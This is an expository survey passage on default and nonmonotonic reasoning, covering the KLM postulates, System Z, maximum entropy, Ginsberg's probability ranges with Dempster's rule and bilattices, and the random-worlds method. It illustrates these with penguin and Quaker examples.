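Dov Gabbay proposed judging a default system by its conclusions instead of its inner workings. The rules are held fixed, and the question is which conclusions the system draws from each possible statement of the facts about a case. Kraus and colleagues developed this idea into a list of requirements. In the table, *A* → *B* means that an agent who knows *A* about the case will conclude *B* by default. "Logically" means by logic together with strict facts such as "all penguins are birds."

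| Requirement | Exact form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | *A* → *A* | If it rains tonight, normally it rains tonight. |
| Left Logical Equivalence | If *A* and *B* are logically equivalent and *A* → *C*, then *B* → *C* | "Yellow and a bird" supports the same conclusions as "a bird and yellow". |
| Right Weakening | If *B* logically implies *C* and *A* → *B*, then *A* → *C* | Birds normally fly, so they normally fly or swim. |
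| Cut | If *A* → *B* and (*A* and *B*) → *C*, then *A* → *C* | We expect rain, and if it rains we expect the horse Fireball to win, so we expect Fireball to win. |
| Cautious Monotonicity | If *A* → *B* and *A* → *C*, then (*A* and *B*) → *C* | We expect rain and we expect Fireball to win, so we expect Fireball to win even if it rains. |
| And | If *A* → *B* and *A* → *C*, then *A* → (*B* and *C*) | We expect rain and we expect Fireball to win, so we expect both. |
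| Or | If *A* → *C* and *B* → *C*, then (*A* or *B*) → *C* | The party will be great if John comes and great if Cathy comes, so it will be great if at least one of them comes. |
| Rational Monotonicity | If *A* → *C*, and the agent does not conclude not-*B* from *A*, then (*A* and *B*) → *C* | We expect a great party and don't expect Peter to stay away, so we expect a great party even if he comes. |
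| Direct inference for defaults | If the knowledge base contains the rule "*A*s are typically *B*s" and says nothing about *c*, then "*c* is an *A*" → "*c* is a *B*" | All we know about Tweety is that she is a penguin, so we conclude that she does not fly. |

Cut and Cautious Monotonicity together mean that learning something we already expected changes none of our other conclusions. Kraus and colleagues call the first five requirements the "rock-bottom properties" of a logical system. The And rule follows from these five, and adding the Or rule gives a stronger system, which they call **P**.

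Poole proposed direct inference for defaults under the name "conditioning", and Bacchus and colleagues renamed it. This principle implies specificity. Since all penguins are birds, "Tweety is a penguin" and "Tweety is a penguin and a bird" are logically equivalent. An agent that concludes from the first that Tweety does not fly must also conclude it from the second, whatever the rule about birds. The plain versions of default logic and circumscription fail this requirement.

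Default logic can also violate Or. Suppose the rules say that the party is normally great if John comes and normally great if Cathy comes, and we know only that one of them will come. In default logic we can apply a rule only after establishing its condition. We haven't established that John is coming or that Cathy is, so we can't conclude that the party will be great. David Makinson showed that default logic can violate Cautious Monotonicity as well.

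Kraus and colleagues show that conclusions drawn by circumscription can depend oddly on ignorance. Suppose an agent assumes that an object is not special unless there is evidence otherwise, and circumscription minimises the special things while holding the beautiful things fixed. If the agent learns that the object is special exactly if it is beautiful, it can no longer conclude that the object is not special, because the object may be beautiful. If it learns instead that the object is either special or beautiful but not both, it also loses the conclusion, because the object may not be beautiful. One of these two statements must be true, yet the agent keeps its conclusion only while it does not know which.

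Not everyone accepts every requirement. The Or rule fails if we read *A* → *C* as "if *A* is all I know, I may suppose *C*". Suppose a sealed envelope contains either a yes or a no. If I know that it contains a yes, or know that it contains a no, someone has probably opened it. But I always know that it contains one or the other, and this is no reason to think that anyone has opened it. Kraus and colleagues reply that the premise should be "I *know* that it contains a yes". The Or rule then leads only to the harmless conclusion that if I know which answer the envelope contains, someone has probably opened it. This reply seems right.

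A more serious objection to Cut is that it lets an agent use a default conclusion as a premise without any loss of confidence, while someone who thinks in probabilities will expect a loss. Suppose *A* → *B* means that the probability of *B* given *A* is at least 0.9. If the probability of rain is 0.9, and the probability that Fireball wins if it rains is 0.9, the probability that Fireball wins may be as low as 0.81. Cautious Monotonicity also fails under this definition. If rain and a win for Fireball each have probability 0.9, the probability of a win given rain may be only 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. An agent who accepts every conclusion above some fixed probability therefore cannot meet these requirements.

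Kraus and colleagues proved that a system's conclusions satisfy **P** exactly when we can reproduce them from an ordering of possible states by how normal they are. Given *A*, the agent concludes whatever is true in all the most normal states in which *A* is true. This ordering may leave some states incomparable. Lehmann and Magidor proved that a system that also satisfies Rational Monotonicity corresponds to a ranked ordering, in which any two states either share a rank or one is more normal than the other. They argued that every reasonable system should satisfy Rational Monotonicity, because an agent should not have to withdraw a conclusion when it learns something it had no reason to rule out. Ginsberg disagreed, and Pollock objected to the corresponding principle for counterfactual statements.

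### Three things about a penguin

Direct inference for defaults applies only when some rule fits exactly what we know, and we usually know more than any one rule covers. If we learn that Tweety is a yellow penguin, for example, we have no rule about yellow penguins and must decide which rules about wider classes still apply to her. Applying those rules when we have no reason not to is called *inheritance*. Bacchus and colleagues test default systems on three cases of it.

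We should still conclude that the yellow penguin does not fly, since nothing suggests that colour matters. Rational Monotonicity gives this result. Direct inference takes us from "penguin" to "does not fly", and no reasonable system would conclude from the rules that penguins are normally not yellow. So we may add "yellow" to what we know and keep the conclusion.

Next, suppose that birds are typically warm-blooded. We expect Tweety the penguin to be warm-blooded too. To get there by Rational Monotonicity, we would start from "bird → warm-blooded" and add "penguin". This is allowed only if the agent does not conclude that birds are normally not penguins. But the other requirements lead to exactly that conclusion:

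1. A bird that is a penguin normally does not fly. By Right Weakening, it normally "is not a penguin or does not fly".
2. A bird that is not a penguin obviously also "is not a penguin or does not fly".
3. By Or, a bird normally "is not a penguin or does not fly".
4. A bird normally flies. By And and Right Weakening, a bird is normally not a penguin.

So Rational Monotonicity does not apply, and because penguins are exceptional in one respect, they inherit none of the other typical properties of birds.

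Finally, suppose that yellow things are typically easy to see. Tweety is yellow, so we expect her to be easy to see even though she is a penguin. Rational Monotonicity lets us add "penguin" to "yellow" only if we don't conclude that yellow things are normally not penguins. Birds are normally not penguins, and things that aren't birds are never penguins, so by Or, things in general are normally not penguins. Unless the agent concludes that things are normally not yellow, Rational Monotonicity then implies that yellow things are normally not penguins, so we can't use it to conclude that Tweety is easy to see. Researchers call this failure the *drowning problem*.

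It is defensible to draw no conclusion about whether penguins are warm-blooded. Penguins are odd birds, so perhaps we should not assume that they are typical in other ways. Lehmann and Magidor take this view of Jon, a short Swede, when most Swedes are tall and blond. They would form no expectation about his hair. If we later learn that most short Swedes are blond, we can add that as a rule. But if the system already implied that Jon is blond, and we then learned that only half of short Swedes are, no true rule we could add would remove the conclusion.

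That argument works only in a language where every rule has the form "*A*s are typically *B*s". Someone who could write "half of short Swedes are blond" could correct the mistake. The argument also doesn't help with the yellow penguin, since the rules give no reason to think that yellow penguins are unusual among yellow things.

### Probabilities close to 1

Ernest Adams had already found a way for probability to satisfy Cut. In *The Logic of Conditionals* (1975), he did not set a fixed threshold for a conditional statement, but asked what happens as its probability approaches 1. Hector Geffner and Judea Pearl applied this idea to default rules, and the result is known as ε-semantics. "Birds typically fly" now means that

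P(Fly | Bird) ≥ 1 − ε

where we may make ε as small as we like. A set of rules supports a further rule *A* → *B* if, for every ε greater than 0, there is a δ greater than 0 such that every probability distribution that gives each of the original rules a probability of at least 1 − δ gives *A* → *B* at least 1 − ε. (Every condition must have a probability above 0.)

In the Fireball example, if the probability of rain and the probability of a win given rain are both at least 1 − δ, the probability of a win is at least (1 − δ)², which is more than 1 − 2δ. To make that probability at least 1 − ε, we only have to take δ = ε/2. Each step still loses some confidence, but for any fixed argument we can make the loss as small as we want by raising the probabilities the rules require.

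The definition also explains why birds are normally not penguins. A bird does not fly with probability at most δ, while a penguin does not fly with probability at least 1 − δ. So the probability that a bird is a penguin is at most δ/(1 − δ), about 1% when δ is 1%.

Lehmann and Magidor gave a new proof of Adams's main result, that for any finite and consistent set of rules, ε-semantics supports exactly the conclusions that follow by **P**. This is a strong argument for **P**, because two quite different starting points lead to the same conclusions. But it also means that ε-semantics supports no inheritance beyond **P**. Suppose our only rule is that birds typically fly. There is a distribution in which one bird in a thousand is yellow, no yellow bird flies, and all other birds do. In it, 99.9% of birds fly, and making yellow birds rarer brings this figure as close to 100% as we like. Since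 a conclusion has to hold in every distribution that fits the rules, we can't conclude that yellow birds typically fly.

Requiring each ordering we consider to satisfy Rational Monotonicity does not repair this. Lehmann and Magidor show that the conclusions holding in all ranked orderings that fit the rules are again exactly those of **P**. To get more conclusions, we have to choose one ordering or one distribution and reason from that.

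### Ranking worlds by the rules they break

Pearl's System Z (1990) chooses a ranking in which every world is as normal as the rules allow. It starts by sorting the rules into levels. A rule goes into level 0 if its condition and conclusion are both true in some world that breaks none of the rules. "Birds fly" is in level 0 because a flying sparrow breaks no rules. "Penguins do not fly" fails the test because a penguin that does not fly breaks the rule about birds. We then set aside the level 0 rules and repeat the test with the rest, which puts the rule about penguins in level 1. If no rule passes at some stage, the rules are inconsistent.

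A world that breaks no rule gets rank 0. Any other world gets a rank one higher than the highest level of the rules it breaks. The agent concludes *B* from *A* if the lowest-ranked world with *A* and *B* ranks below every world with *A* and not-*B*. If Tweety is a penguin, the lowest-ranked world where she does not fly has rank 1, and the lowest-ranked world where she flies has rank 2. The agent therefore concludes that Tweety does not fly, and reaches the same conclusion if she is a yellow penguin.

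The rules "birds are warm-blooded" and "yellow things are easy to see" are also in level 0. Tweety already breaks one level 0 rule by being a penguin that doesn't fly. If she is also cold-blooded, she breaks two, but her rank is still 1 because it depends only on the highest level at which she breaks a rule. Her rank is the same whether she is warm-blooded or cold-blooded, so System Z draws no conclusion about her blood. For the same reason, it draws no conclusion about how easy she is to see.

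Lehmann and Magidor's *rational closure* is the same construction in other terms. Their algorithm for it needs on the order of *n*² tests of whether a set of ordinary logical formulas is consistent, where *n* is the number of rules. They proposed that any reasonable system should draw at least the conclusions rational closure does, and possibly more. According to *On Rational Entailment for Propositional Typicality Logic* (2018), rational closure is still the usual starting point for building systems that draw more conclusions.

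Goldszmidt, Morris and Pearl (1990), in *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, draw more conclusions from the rules. Among all probability distributions that satisfy each rule to within ε, they choose the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ P(*w*) log P(*w*), summed over all worlds *w*. This *maximum entropy* distribution adds the least information to the rules. The agent concludes *B* from *A* if the probability of *B* given *A* in this distribution approaches 1 as ε approaches 0.

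They show that for small ε, the probability of a world depends only on the rules it breaks. Each rule *r* has a whole-number cost κ(*r*), and a world that breaks rules with a total cost of *k* has a probability roughly proportional to ε to the power *k*. A rule is satisfied to within ε when its cheapest exception costs at least one more than the cheapest world in which it holds. If each rule has some world that breaks it and no other, the costs therefore satisfy

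κ(*r*) = 1 + the lowest total cost of any world in which the condition and the conclusion of *r* are both true.

The three rules in level 0 each cost 1. The rule that penguins do not fly costs 2, because a penguin that obeys it has to break the rule about birds. Now we can compare the possibilities for Tweety the yellow penguin by adding up their costs:

| What Tweety is like | Rules broken | Cost |
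|---|---|---|
| Does not fly, warm-blooded, easy to see | Birds fly | 1 |
| Does not fly, cold-blooded, easy to see | Birds fly; birds are warm-blooded | 2 |
| Does not fly, warm-blooded, hard to see | Birds fly; yellow things are easy to see | 2 |
| Flies, warm-blooded, easy to see | Penguins do not fly | 2 |

All three expected conclusions follow, because each departure from them adds to the penalty. Goldszmidt and colleagues compare the method to circumscription, which also prefers worlds with less abnormality. In this method, though, the weights come from the rules, so nobody has to set priorities by hand.

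The method's simple equation works only if, for each rule, some possible world breaks that rule and no other. The rules "Swedes are blond", "Swedes are civilized" and "Swedes are civilized and blond" don't meet this condition, because breaking either of the first two also breaks the third. According to the paper, it is not clear how to compute the costs in general when the condition fails.

The answers also depend on how we divide up the rules. If we write "Swedes are typically tall" and "Swedes are typically blond" as two rules, a short blond Swede violates one rule and a short dark one violates two, so we conclude that Jon is blond. If we write the single rule "Swedes are typically tall and blond", both violate it equally and we conclude nothing about Jon's hair. By And and Right Weakening, anyone who accepts the two rules should accept the single one and vice versa. Left Logical Equivalence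 does not prevent this difference, because it applies to the facts about a case and not to the rules. Perhaps the two versions differ in meaning, since someone who states two rules may mean to treat height and hair colour separately. But then whoever writes the rules has to know that the wording carries this information.

The method also gives every rule the same ε, which treats exceptions to all of them as about equally rare. *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling* (Goldszmidt and Pearl, 1996) allows rules with different levels of firmness. Exceptions to these rules still become vanishingly rare, so the approach cannot express a rule that holds for nine birds in ten. Ginsberg instead attached ranges of ordinary probabilities to default rules.

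## Ginsberg's position: probability ranges and graded truth values for defaults

At the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, a panel discussed whether programs for nonmonotonic reasoning should use probabilities. Some speakers said that probabilities are unintuitive, that nobody has the numbers and that the approach is unsuitable, while others said the opposite. Neither side gave much support for its claims, as Ginsberg complained the next year in his paper *Does Probability Have a Place in Non-monotonic Reasoning?*

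Ginsberg, then at Stanford, argued that programs should use numbers for some nonmonotonic reasoning. He thought that MYCIN, a medical program that attached certainty scores to its rules, had already shown that they can. Whether they should depends on whether a program can get the numbers it needs and whether it works better with them.

The answer may vary with the purpose of a default rule. McCarthy, in his paper on applications of circumscription, listed seven uses of nonmonotonic reasoning:

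1. A convention between speakers. A customer who orders a birdcage has to say so if the bird can't fly.
2. A convention for databases, like the one that lets Reiter's traveller assume that an unlisted flight doesn't exist.
3. A rule for making conjectures, such as that a tool we know to be present will work.
4. A policy, such as that the meeting is on Wednesday unless somebody decides otherwise.
5. A shorthand for probabilistic information when nobody has the numbers.
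6. Reasoning about one's own knowledge, as in "if I had an elder brother, I'd know it".
7. Rules of everyday physics and psychology, such as that people eat when they are hungry unless something prevents them.

Probability suits the shorthand, the conjectures and the everyday rules, because these fail at some rate that we could try to estimate. It has little to do with the conventions, which, as McCarthy noted, don't require most birds to fly. If most customers kept penguins, the convention about cages would be inefficient, but nobody would draw a wrong conclusion from it. The policy about Wednesday also doesn't summarize how often past meetings fell on that day. Reasoning about an elder brother is a mixed case. We could estimate how reliable such self-knowledge is, but the inference doesn't rest on how common elder brothers are. Ginsberg's examples concern birds, ostriches and the weather,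 where rates of failure make sense.

### Where the numbers come from

Ginsberg sympathized with the objection that nobody has the prior probabilities that Bayesian methods need. Others at the 1985 conference did not think the objection called for anything new. Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* (1985) argued that ordinary probability is enough and that default logic makes more sense within it.

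Ginsberg instead gave each rule a range of probabilities, much like one of Kyburg's intervals, and calculated it from the rule's record of successes and failures. Suppose we have tested the rule *t* times and it has succeeded *s* times. If its real rate of success is *p*, Chebyshev's inequality says that the chance of observing a rate at least *d* away from *p* is at most *p*(1 − *p*)/(*td*²). Ginsberg chose a number *g*, which he called "gullibility", and the range contains every *p* for which this bound, with *d* set to the distance between *p* and *s*/*t*, is at least *g*. Solving for the two ends gives

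*p* = [1 + 2*sg* ± √(1 + 4*sg*(1 − *s*/*t*))] / [2(1 + *tg*)].

If three tests out of four succeed and *g* is 5/12, the range is [3/8, 15/16]. The lower end is 3/8 away from the observed rate of 3/4, and the bound there is (3/8 × 5/8)/(4 × 9/64) = 5/12, as it should be. With the same *g*, further tests change the range as follows:

| Successes | Tests | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | [0, 1] |
| 3 | 4 | [0.375, 0.938] |
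| 4 | 5 | [0.455, 0.950] |
| 3 | 5 | [0.287, 0.848] |
| 75 | 100 | [0.678, 0.811] |

One more success raises the lower end by 0.08 and the upper end by only 0.01, and one more failure lowers both ends by about 0.09. An agent with a gullibility of 0 stays at [0, 1] whatever the test results. The ranges are wider than necessary because Chebyshev's inequality gives a loose bound. For example, if the real rate is 3/8, the chance that four tests give a result at least as far from the expected number of successes as three is about 0.30, while the Chebyshev bound is 0.42. Ginsberg also gave a version that uses the normal approximation.

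We can also use the formula to recover *s* and *t* from a range and *g*, which lets us check an expert's guess. If *g* is 5/12, an expert who gives "birds fly" the range [0.7, 1] is claiming experience equivalent to between five and six tests without a failure.

This partly answers the objection about numbers, because the system needs only one number, *g*, instead of a prior for every statement. But someone still has to choose *g*, and two agents with the same evidence and different values of *g* will have different ranges, which Kyburg would not have allowed. A larger difficulty is that the tests must be a fair sample of the cases where we will use the rule. Four pigeons in a park are little evidence about birds in general, and the formula does not take this into account.

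### Combining two ranges

*Non-Monotonic Reasoning Using Dempster's Rule* (Ginsberg 1984) followed up Elaine Rich's suggestion to label the links in a semantic network, a graph that connects concepts such as "bird" and "flies", with degrees of confidence. Ginsberg treated the labels as ranges of probabilities. Because two default rules often apply to the same question, he combined their ranges using the statistician Arthur Dempster's rule, which Glenn Shafer had made the center of a theory of evidence.

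In this theory, a piece of evidence distributes a total weight of 1 over sets of possibilities. To combine two pieces of evidence, we multiply the weight that the first gives to a set *B* by the weight that the second gives to a set *C*, and assign the product to the possibilities that *B* and *C* share. If they share none, we discard the product. We then scale up the remaining weights so that they again add up to 1:

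*m*(*A*) = Σ *m*₁(*B*)*m*₂(*C*) over all *B*, *C* whose common part is *A*, divided by Σ *m*₁(*B*)*m*₂(*C*) over all *B*, *C* that have a common part.

On a yes-or-no question there are only three sets to consider: yes, no, and "either". We can write the range [*a*, 1 − *b*] as a pair (*a*, *b*), where *a* is the weight for yes, *b* is the weight for no, and the rest is uncommitted. Combining (*a*, *b*) with (*c*, *d*) gives

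- weight for yes: 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)/(1 − *ad* − *bc*)
- weight for no: 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *d*)/(1 − *ad* − *bc*)

Suppose one rule gives the success of a beach party the range [0.6, 1] and another gives it [0, 0.5]. As pairs of weights for and against success, these are (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.5). Combining them puts 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of the total weight on the contradiction, and this is discarded. That leaves 0.3 for success, 0.2 for failure and 0.2 uncommitted. Dividing each by 0.7 gives 0.43, 0.29 and 0.29, so the combined range is [0.43, 0.71]. If the second rule had given [0.5, 1], both rules would have supported success, and the combined range would have been [0.8, 1].

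Kyburg's procedure has no such step. When its rules favor neither of two conflicting classes, it drops both. Dempster's rule nearly always gives an answer, but it assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent. If 90% of songbirds fly and 90% of birds that nest in trees fly, the rule can combine two ranges of [0.9, 1] into [0.99, 1], even though the two figures come largely from the same birds. The rule is not arbitrary, since we can derive it by counting possible worlds, but the derivation holds only under certain conditions.

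### Stopping early

Existing default systems generally tried to settle whether a default was valid before using it. To conclude that Tweety flies, the program first tried to prove that she doesn't. If there was no such proof, the search might never end. If the program later learned that Tweety was an ostrich, it needed a separate mechanism to withdraw the conclusion. Ginsberg thought attaching a number to the conclusion would help with both problems, since the number shows that stronger evidence could still reverse the conclusion.

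Ginsberg proposed two cutoffs, *c*₁ and *c*₂. The program ignores any inference that would change the probability by less than *c*₁. For example, it almost never rains in southern California, so someone planning a beach party there need not consider rain. The program stops as soon as the probability of an answer exceeds *c*₂. If baseball's All-Star Game is in Los Angeles on the day of the party and a friend is giving away tickets, the planner should pick another day instead of looking for an obscure proof that people will come anyway. If *c*₁ is 0 and *c*₂ is 1, the program considers everything and is no faster than the older methods. If both are 1, only ordinary deduction is left.

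Ginsberg put these ideas into MRS, a Stanford tool that about twenty development groups used to build expert systems. *Implementing Probabilistic Reasoning* (Ginsberg 2013), written in 1985 but put online much later, describes the work. Its rules include "birds fly", with the pair (0.7, 0), and "ostriches fly", with the pair (0, 1), which means that no ostrich flies. For Tweety the ostrich, Dempster's rule correctly gives (0, 1), since a certain rule overrides an uncertain one. But if the cutoff *c*₂ is 0.7 and the program tries the rule about birds first, it will accept that Tweety flies and never reach the rule about ostriches. Ginsberg acknowledged that the cutoffs are not logically sound but thought them worthwhile because complete nonmonotonic inference is undecidable. Errors can also accumulate if later steps treat accepted statements as certain, since ten independent statements that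 each have probability 0.9 have only a 0.35 probability of all being true.

Ginsberg also found difficulties with the program. When the value of one statement changes, the program has to remove that statement's old contribution to other statements and add the new one, so it must remember which rules it has applied and with what values. The most serious difficulty, according to Ginsberg, is that when the program searches for someone who is a crook, it has to keep a list of partly supported candidates until it has tried every rule.

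Ginsberg reported that the probabilistic additions slowed MRS down by "perhaps 5%". He measured this with both cutoffs at 1, so the figure is the slowdown for someone using the system for ordinary deduction. It does not measure whether probability makes default reasoning faster or better. He said that the most important experiment, running the same large problem with and without probabilities, had not yet been done.

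### The penguin again

The ostrich case works because that rule has no exceptions. In *Default Reasoning and the Transferable Belief Model*, a paper from 1990, Smets and Hsia (2013) show that Dempster's rule can give unwanted results when both rules have exceptions. Suppose "birds fly" has weight 0.9 and "penguins do not fly" has weight 0.95. We want a weight of 0.95 for Tweety the penguin not flying, with 0.05 uncommitted. Dempster's rule gives only 0.66, with 0.31 for her flying. If we raise the weight of the rule about birds to 0.99, the weight for her flying rises to 0.83, so the program gives more weight to a penguin flying as the rule about birds in general becomes more reliable.

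Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, argues that the fault lies in encoding each rule as a separate piece of evidence and combining them all in the same way. Once we know that Tweety is both a bird and a penguin, the fact that all penguins are birds no longer affects the result, so we would get the same numbers if all birds were penguins.

Pearl also objects to what the numbers mean. In his interpretation, the weight for a statement is the probability that the evidence *proves* it, which can be lower than the probability that it is true. Suppose that Ann will be late with certainty 0.9 if she drives and with certainty 0.7 if she doesn't. Even if we don't know whether she drives, our degree of belief that she will be late should be at least 0.7. If we write the two rules as "either she doesn't drive or she is late" and "either she drives or she is late", we can prove that she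 is late only if both rules hold, so Dempster's rule gives 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

Pearl lists Ginsberg among those who write rules in this way. That seems only partly fair, because Ginsberg insists in his paper on MRS that the number attached to a rule is the probability of the conclusion given the condition, not the probability of an "either/or" statement. The objection about penguins still applies, because it depends only on how the program combines the results.

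Ginsberg's remedy is a rule about rules, which tells the program not to apply a rule to a set if it has a corresponding rule for a subset. This principle, specificity, gives 0.95 for Tweety. Pearl calls such additions "special programming fixes" and doubts that a theory which needs them explains how evidence works. The criticism also applies to Kyburg, who had to state specificity as a separate rule. But the remedy only covers cases where one class contains the other, so it doesn't help with the songbirds and the tree-nesting birds.

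In *A Model for Non-Monotonic Reasoning Using Dempster's Rule*, also from 1990, Mary McLeish tried to repair the combination itself (Deutsch-McLeish, 2013). She argues that the two rules are not independent and do not concern the same possibilities, since one is about all birds and the other only about penguins. She splits the possibilities into four: flying penguins, non-flying penguins, other flying birds and other non-flying birds. The rule about birds gives a weight of 0.9 to the two kinds of flying bird together. The rule about penguins gives a weight of 0.95 to everything except flying penguins. Both sets include the other flying birds, so there is no contradiction and nothing to discard. After combination, the weight for "birds fly" is still 0.9, and the range for flying penguins is [0, 0.05].

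The old result comes back, however, if we now use Dempster's rule to add that Tweety is a penguin. This eliminates the weight of 0.855 on other flying birds, and scaling up the remainder again gives 0.31 for flying and 0.66 for not flying. McLeish acknowledges that the order of the steps makes no difference and concludes that we should not apply the information about birds to penguins in this way at all. Her model lets the two rules coexist without distorting each other, but to get an answer about Tweety, we still have to decide to use the part about penguins.

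Smets and Hsia instead write that *typical* birds fly, that birds are typical with weight 0.9, and that penguins are not typical birds. This blocks the rule about birds and gives 0.95 for Tweety. But the program then assigns belief 0.9 to the claim that anything it meets is not a penguin, which they admit might be a reason to reject the method. Pearl's *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"* develops this into an objection. Suppose that things that look like penguins usually are penguins, and that Tim looks like one. If this rule also has weight 0.9, it conflicts with the belief that things are typical, and the weight for Tim's being a penguin is only about 0.47. Smets and Hsia's second version avoids such backward effects by adding variables such as "I learn that it is a bird". The writer of the rules then has to add a variable for each rule that should work in only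 one direction, much as users of default logic had to spell out exceptions by hand.

### Truth values with two orders

Ginsberg's ranges, combination rule and cutoffs all start from probabilities, but his other main proposal, a single framework meant to contain the competing systems of nonmonotonic reasoning, does not. These systems include default logic, circumscription and truth maintenance (the bookkeeping that lets a program withdraw conclusions when their reasons fail). In 1987 he collected the main papers on them in *Readings in Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, which later authors often cite as their one reference for the range of systems. *Multi-valued logics* (Ginsberg 1986) sets out the framework, and he published a longer version in 1988.

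The framework gives each statement a label and orders the labels in two ways, by how true they are and by how much we know. Ginsberg took the order by truth from Dana Scott and the order by knowledge from Erik Sandewall. A set of labels with both orders, in which any two labels have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound in each, is a *bilattice*. (The two orders also have to fit together.) The smallest interesting one has four labels: true, false, unknown and contradictory. For default logic Ginsberg used seven, which depend on Reiter's extensions (the sets of beliefs that the default rules can lead to):

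| Label | When a statement gets it |
|---|---|
| True | It follows from the facts |
| False | Its negation follows from the facts |
| True by default | It is true in some extensions and false in none |
| False by default | It is false in some extensions and true in none |
| Both by default | It is true in some extensions and false in others |
| Unknown | No extension settles it |
| Contradictory | The facts prove both it and its negation |

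Ginsberg proved that if we label the facts "true" and the default rules "true by default", a general definition of inference on bilattices produces the labels in the table. Default logic is therefore a special case of this inference, and so is truth maintenance if each label consists of the reasons for and against a statement.

Suppose a program concludes by default that Tweety flies. If it stores this as a plain truth and then learns for certain that she can't fly, its knowledge becomes inconsistent. If it labels the conclusion "true by default" instead, it can replace the label with "false" without having recorded why it drew the conclusion. The new label is much lower in the order by truth but higher in the order by knowledge, since a proved statement ranks above a default.

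This doesn't always work. Suppose that birds fly by default and that flying things are stupid by default. Given that Tweety is a bird, the program labels both "Tweety flies" and "Tweety is stupid" as true by default. When it is told that she can't fly, the second rule no longer applies, and "Tweety is stupid" goes back to unknown. The new information makes one label more definite and the other less definite, so the program needs to keep track of the reasons for its labels. Ginsberg thought it valuable to identify the cases where this cannot happen, because a program can handle them with simple updates.

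Probability ranges could serve as labels too. The range [0.6, 0.9] ranks above [0.2, 0.4] in truth and above [0, 1] in knowledge. Ginsberg left probabilistic schemes to future work in 1986, and Melvin Fitting later counted logics with probabilistic values among the examples of bilattices in an abstract on PhilArchive. Dempster's rule does not work as the operation that pools knowledge, because combining a label with itself in a lattice changes nothing, whereas Dempster's rule turns two copies of [0.6, 1] into [0.84, 1]. The bilattice operation suits cases where the same information may arrive twice, while Dempster's rule suits separate pieces of evidence.

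*Notes on Ginsberg's multivalued logics* (Schaerf, 1991), the main published criticism, finds the two orders intuitively appealing but identifies flaws in the system and proposes changes to give it a sounder semantics. The table also shows a limit of the system. With plain default rules, Tweety the penguin still has two extensions, so "Tweety flies" is labelled "both by default". This label records the conflict without resolving it, so a preference for the more specific rule again has to come from elsewhere.

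The labels also don't record which conclusions hold in the same extension. Suppose we add to the example of Dick, the Quaker and Republican, that pacifists typically go on peace marches and that people who are not pacifists typically own guns. In one extension Dick is a pacifist and marches, and in the other he is not a pacifist and owns a gun. "Dick marches" and "Dick owns a gun" are therefore both true by default. Anyone who works from the labels alone will conclude by default that Dick does both, although there is no extension in which he does. Similarly, the probabilities of two statements don't determine the probability that both are true. For that we need a distribution over whole worlds.

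## The random-worlds method and how it computes a degree of belief

Bacchus and colleagues obtain a distribution over worlds by giving every world the same weight. The knowledge base contains everything the agent knows, including whatever a Bayesian would put into a prior distribution, so the agent has no further information that could make one world more likely than another.

The *principle of indifference* is the old rule of treating possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to prefer any of them. Jacob Bernoulli and others made it part of the definition of probability, and Laplace applied it with great success. It later fell into disrepute, largely because it leads to paradoxes when there are infinitely many possibilities. The random-worlds method avoids those paradoxes by applying the principle only to finite collections of worlds, though the answers can still depend on which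 properties the language has words for.

### Facts, statistics and defaults in one language

An agent can only put everything it knows into the knowledge base if the language can express it. The method therefore starts from first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "all", "some" and relations between individuals, and adds terms for proportions. If we write "prop" for a proportion, the doctor's figure for jaundice becomes

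prop(Hepatitis | Jaundice) ≈₁ 0.8

where ≈ means "within some small tolerance of". An exact 80% would imply that the number of jaundiced patients is a multiple of five, which nobody who quotes the figure intends. The signs carry numbers because some figures are more accurate than others. Two statements share a tolerance only if their signs have the same number.

The random-worlds method represents "Birds typically fly" as prop(Fly | Bird) ≈₂ 1. This resembles ε-semantics, but ε-semantics uses the same kind of probability for the rule about birds and the conclusion about Tweety. In the random-worlds method, the rule is a statistical statement and the conclusion is a degree of belief.

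The tolerance has to be relative to the class that the statement is about. With a tolerance of 0.01, "penguins typically do not fly" means that at most 0.01 of penguins fly. If the rule instead limited flying penguins to 0.01 of all animals, and one animal in a thousand were a penguin, the rule would be true even if every penguin flew.

The language can also handle rules that are awkward for older systems. Suppose elephants typically like zookeepers but typically do not like the zookeeper Fred. In Reiter's default logic, a general rule stands for all its instances, so the first rule includes the instance that elephants typically like Fred if he is a zookeeper, which conflicts with the second rule. Bacchus and colleagues instead write the first rule as a statement that in almost all pairs of an elephant and a zookeeper, the elephant likes the zookeeper. If there are many zookeepers, Fred appears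 in only a small fraction of these pairs, so both rules can be true. The language can also put one default inside another, as in "people who normally go to bed late normally rise late".

### Counting the worlds

A world over a domain of *N* individuals is a complete description of which individuals have each property, which pairs of them stand in each relation, and which individual each name refers to. The degree of belief in a statement *S*, for a given *N* and given tolerances, is

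(number of worlds in which *S* and the knowledge base are both true) / (number of worlds in which the knowledge base is true).

Suppose a domain has five patients who all have jaundice, exactly four of whom have hepatitis. There are five ways to choose the patient without hepatitis. For each choice, the name "Eric" may refer to any of the five patients, so 25 worlds fit the knowledge base. Eric has hepatitis in four of the five worlds for each choice, or 20 in all. The degree of belief that Eric has hepatitis is therefore 20/25 = 0.8, the same as direct inference gives.

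Adding a property that is not in the knowledge base, such as being tall, does not change the degree of belief. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to choose who is tall, so there are now 800 worlds, and Eric has hepatitis in 640 of them. If the doctor learns that Eric is tall, 400 worlds remain, and he has hepatitis in 320 of them. The degree of belief is still 0.8, even though the knowledge base does not include a statement that height is irrelevant.

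The answer of 0.8 doesn't require equal weights, only that "Eric" is equally likely to refer to any of the patients. Suppose we gave ten times as much weight to the worlds in which one particular patient is the healthy one. For each choice of healthy patient, "Eric" would still refer to a patient with hepatitis in four cases out of five, so the answer would still be 0.8. Bacchus and colleagues cite work by Koller and Halpern showing that similar results hold for some other priors. Other answers from the method do depend on the equal weights.

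### Why the size of the domain goes to infinity first

The agent usually does not know *N*, only that it is large, or the tolerances, only that they are small. The method therefore lets *N* grow without limit while holding the tolerances fixed, and then lets the tolerances shrink to 0:

degree of belief = lim (tolerances → 0) lim (*N* → ∞) of the proportion above.

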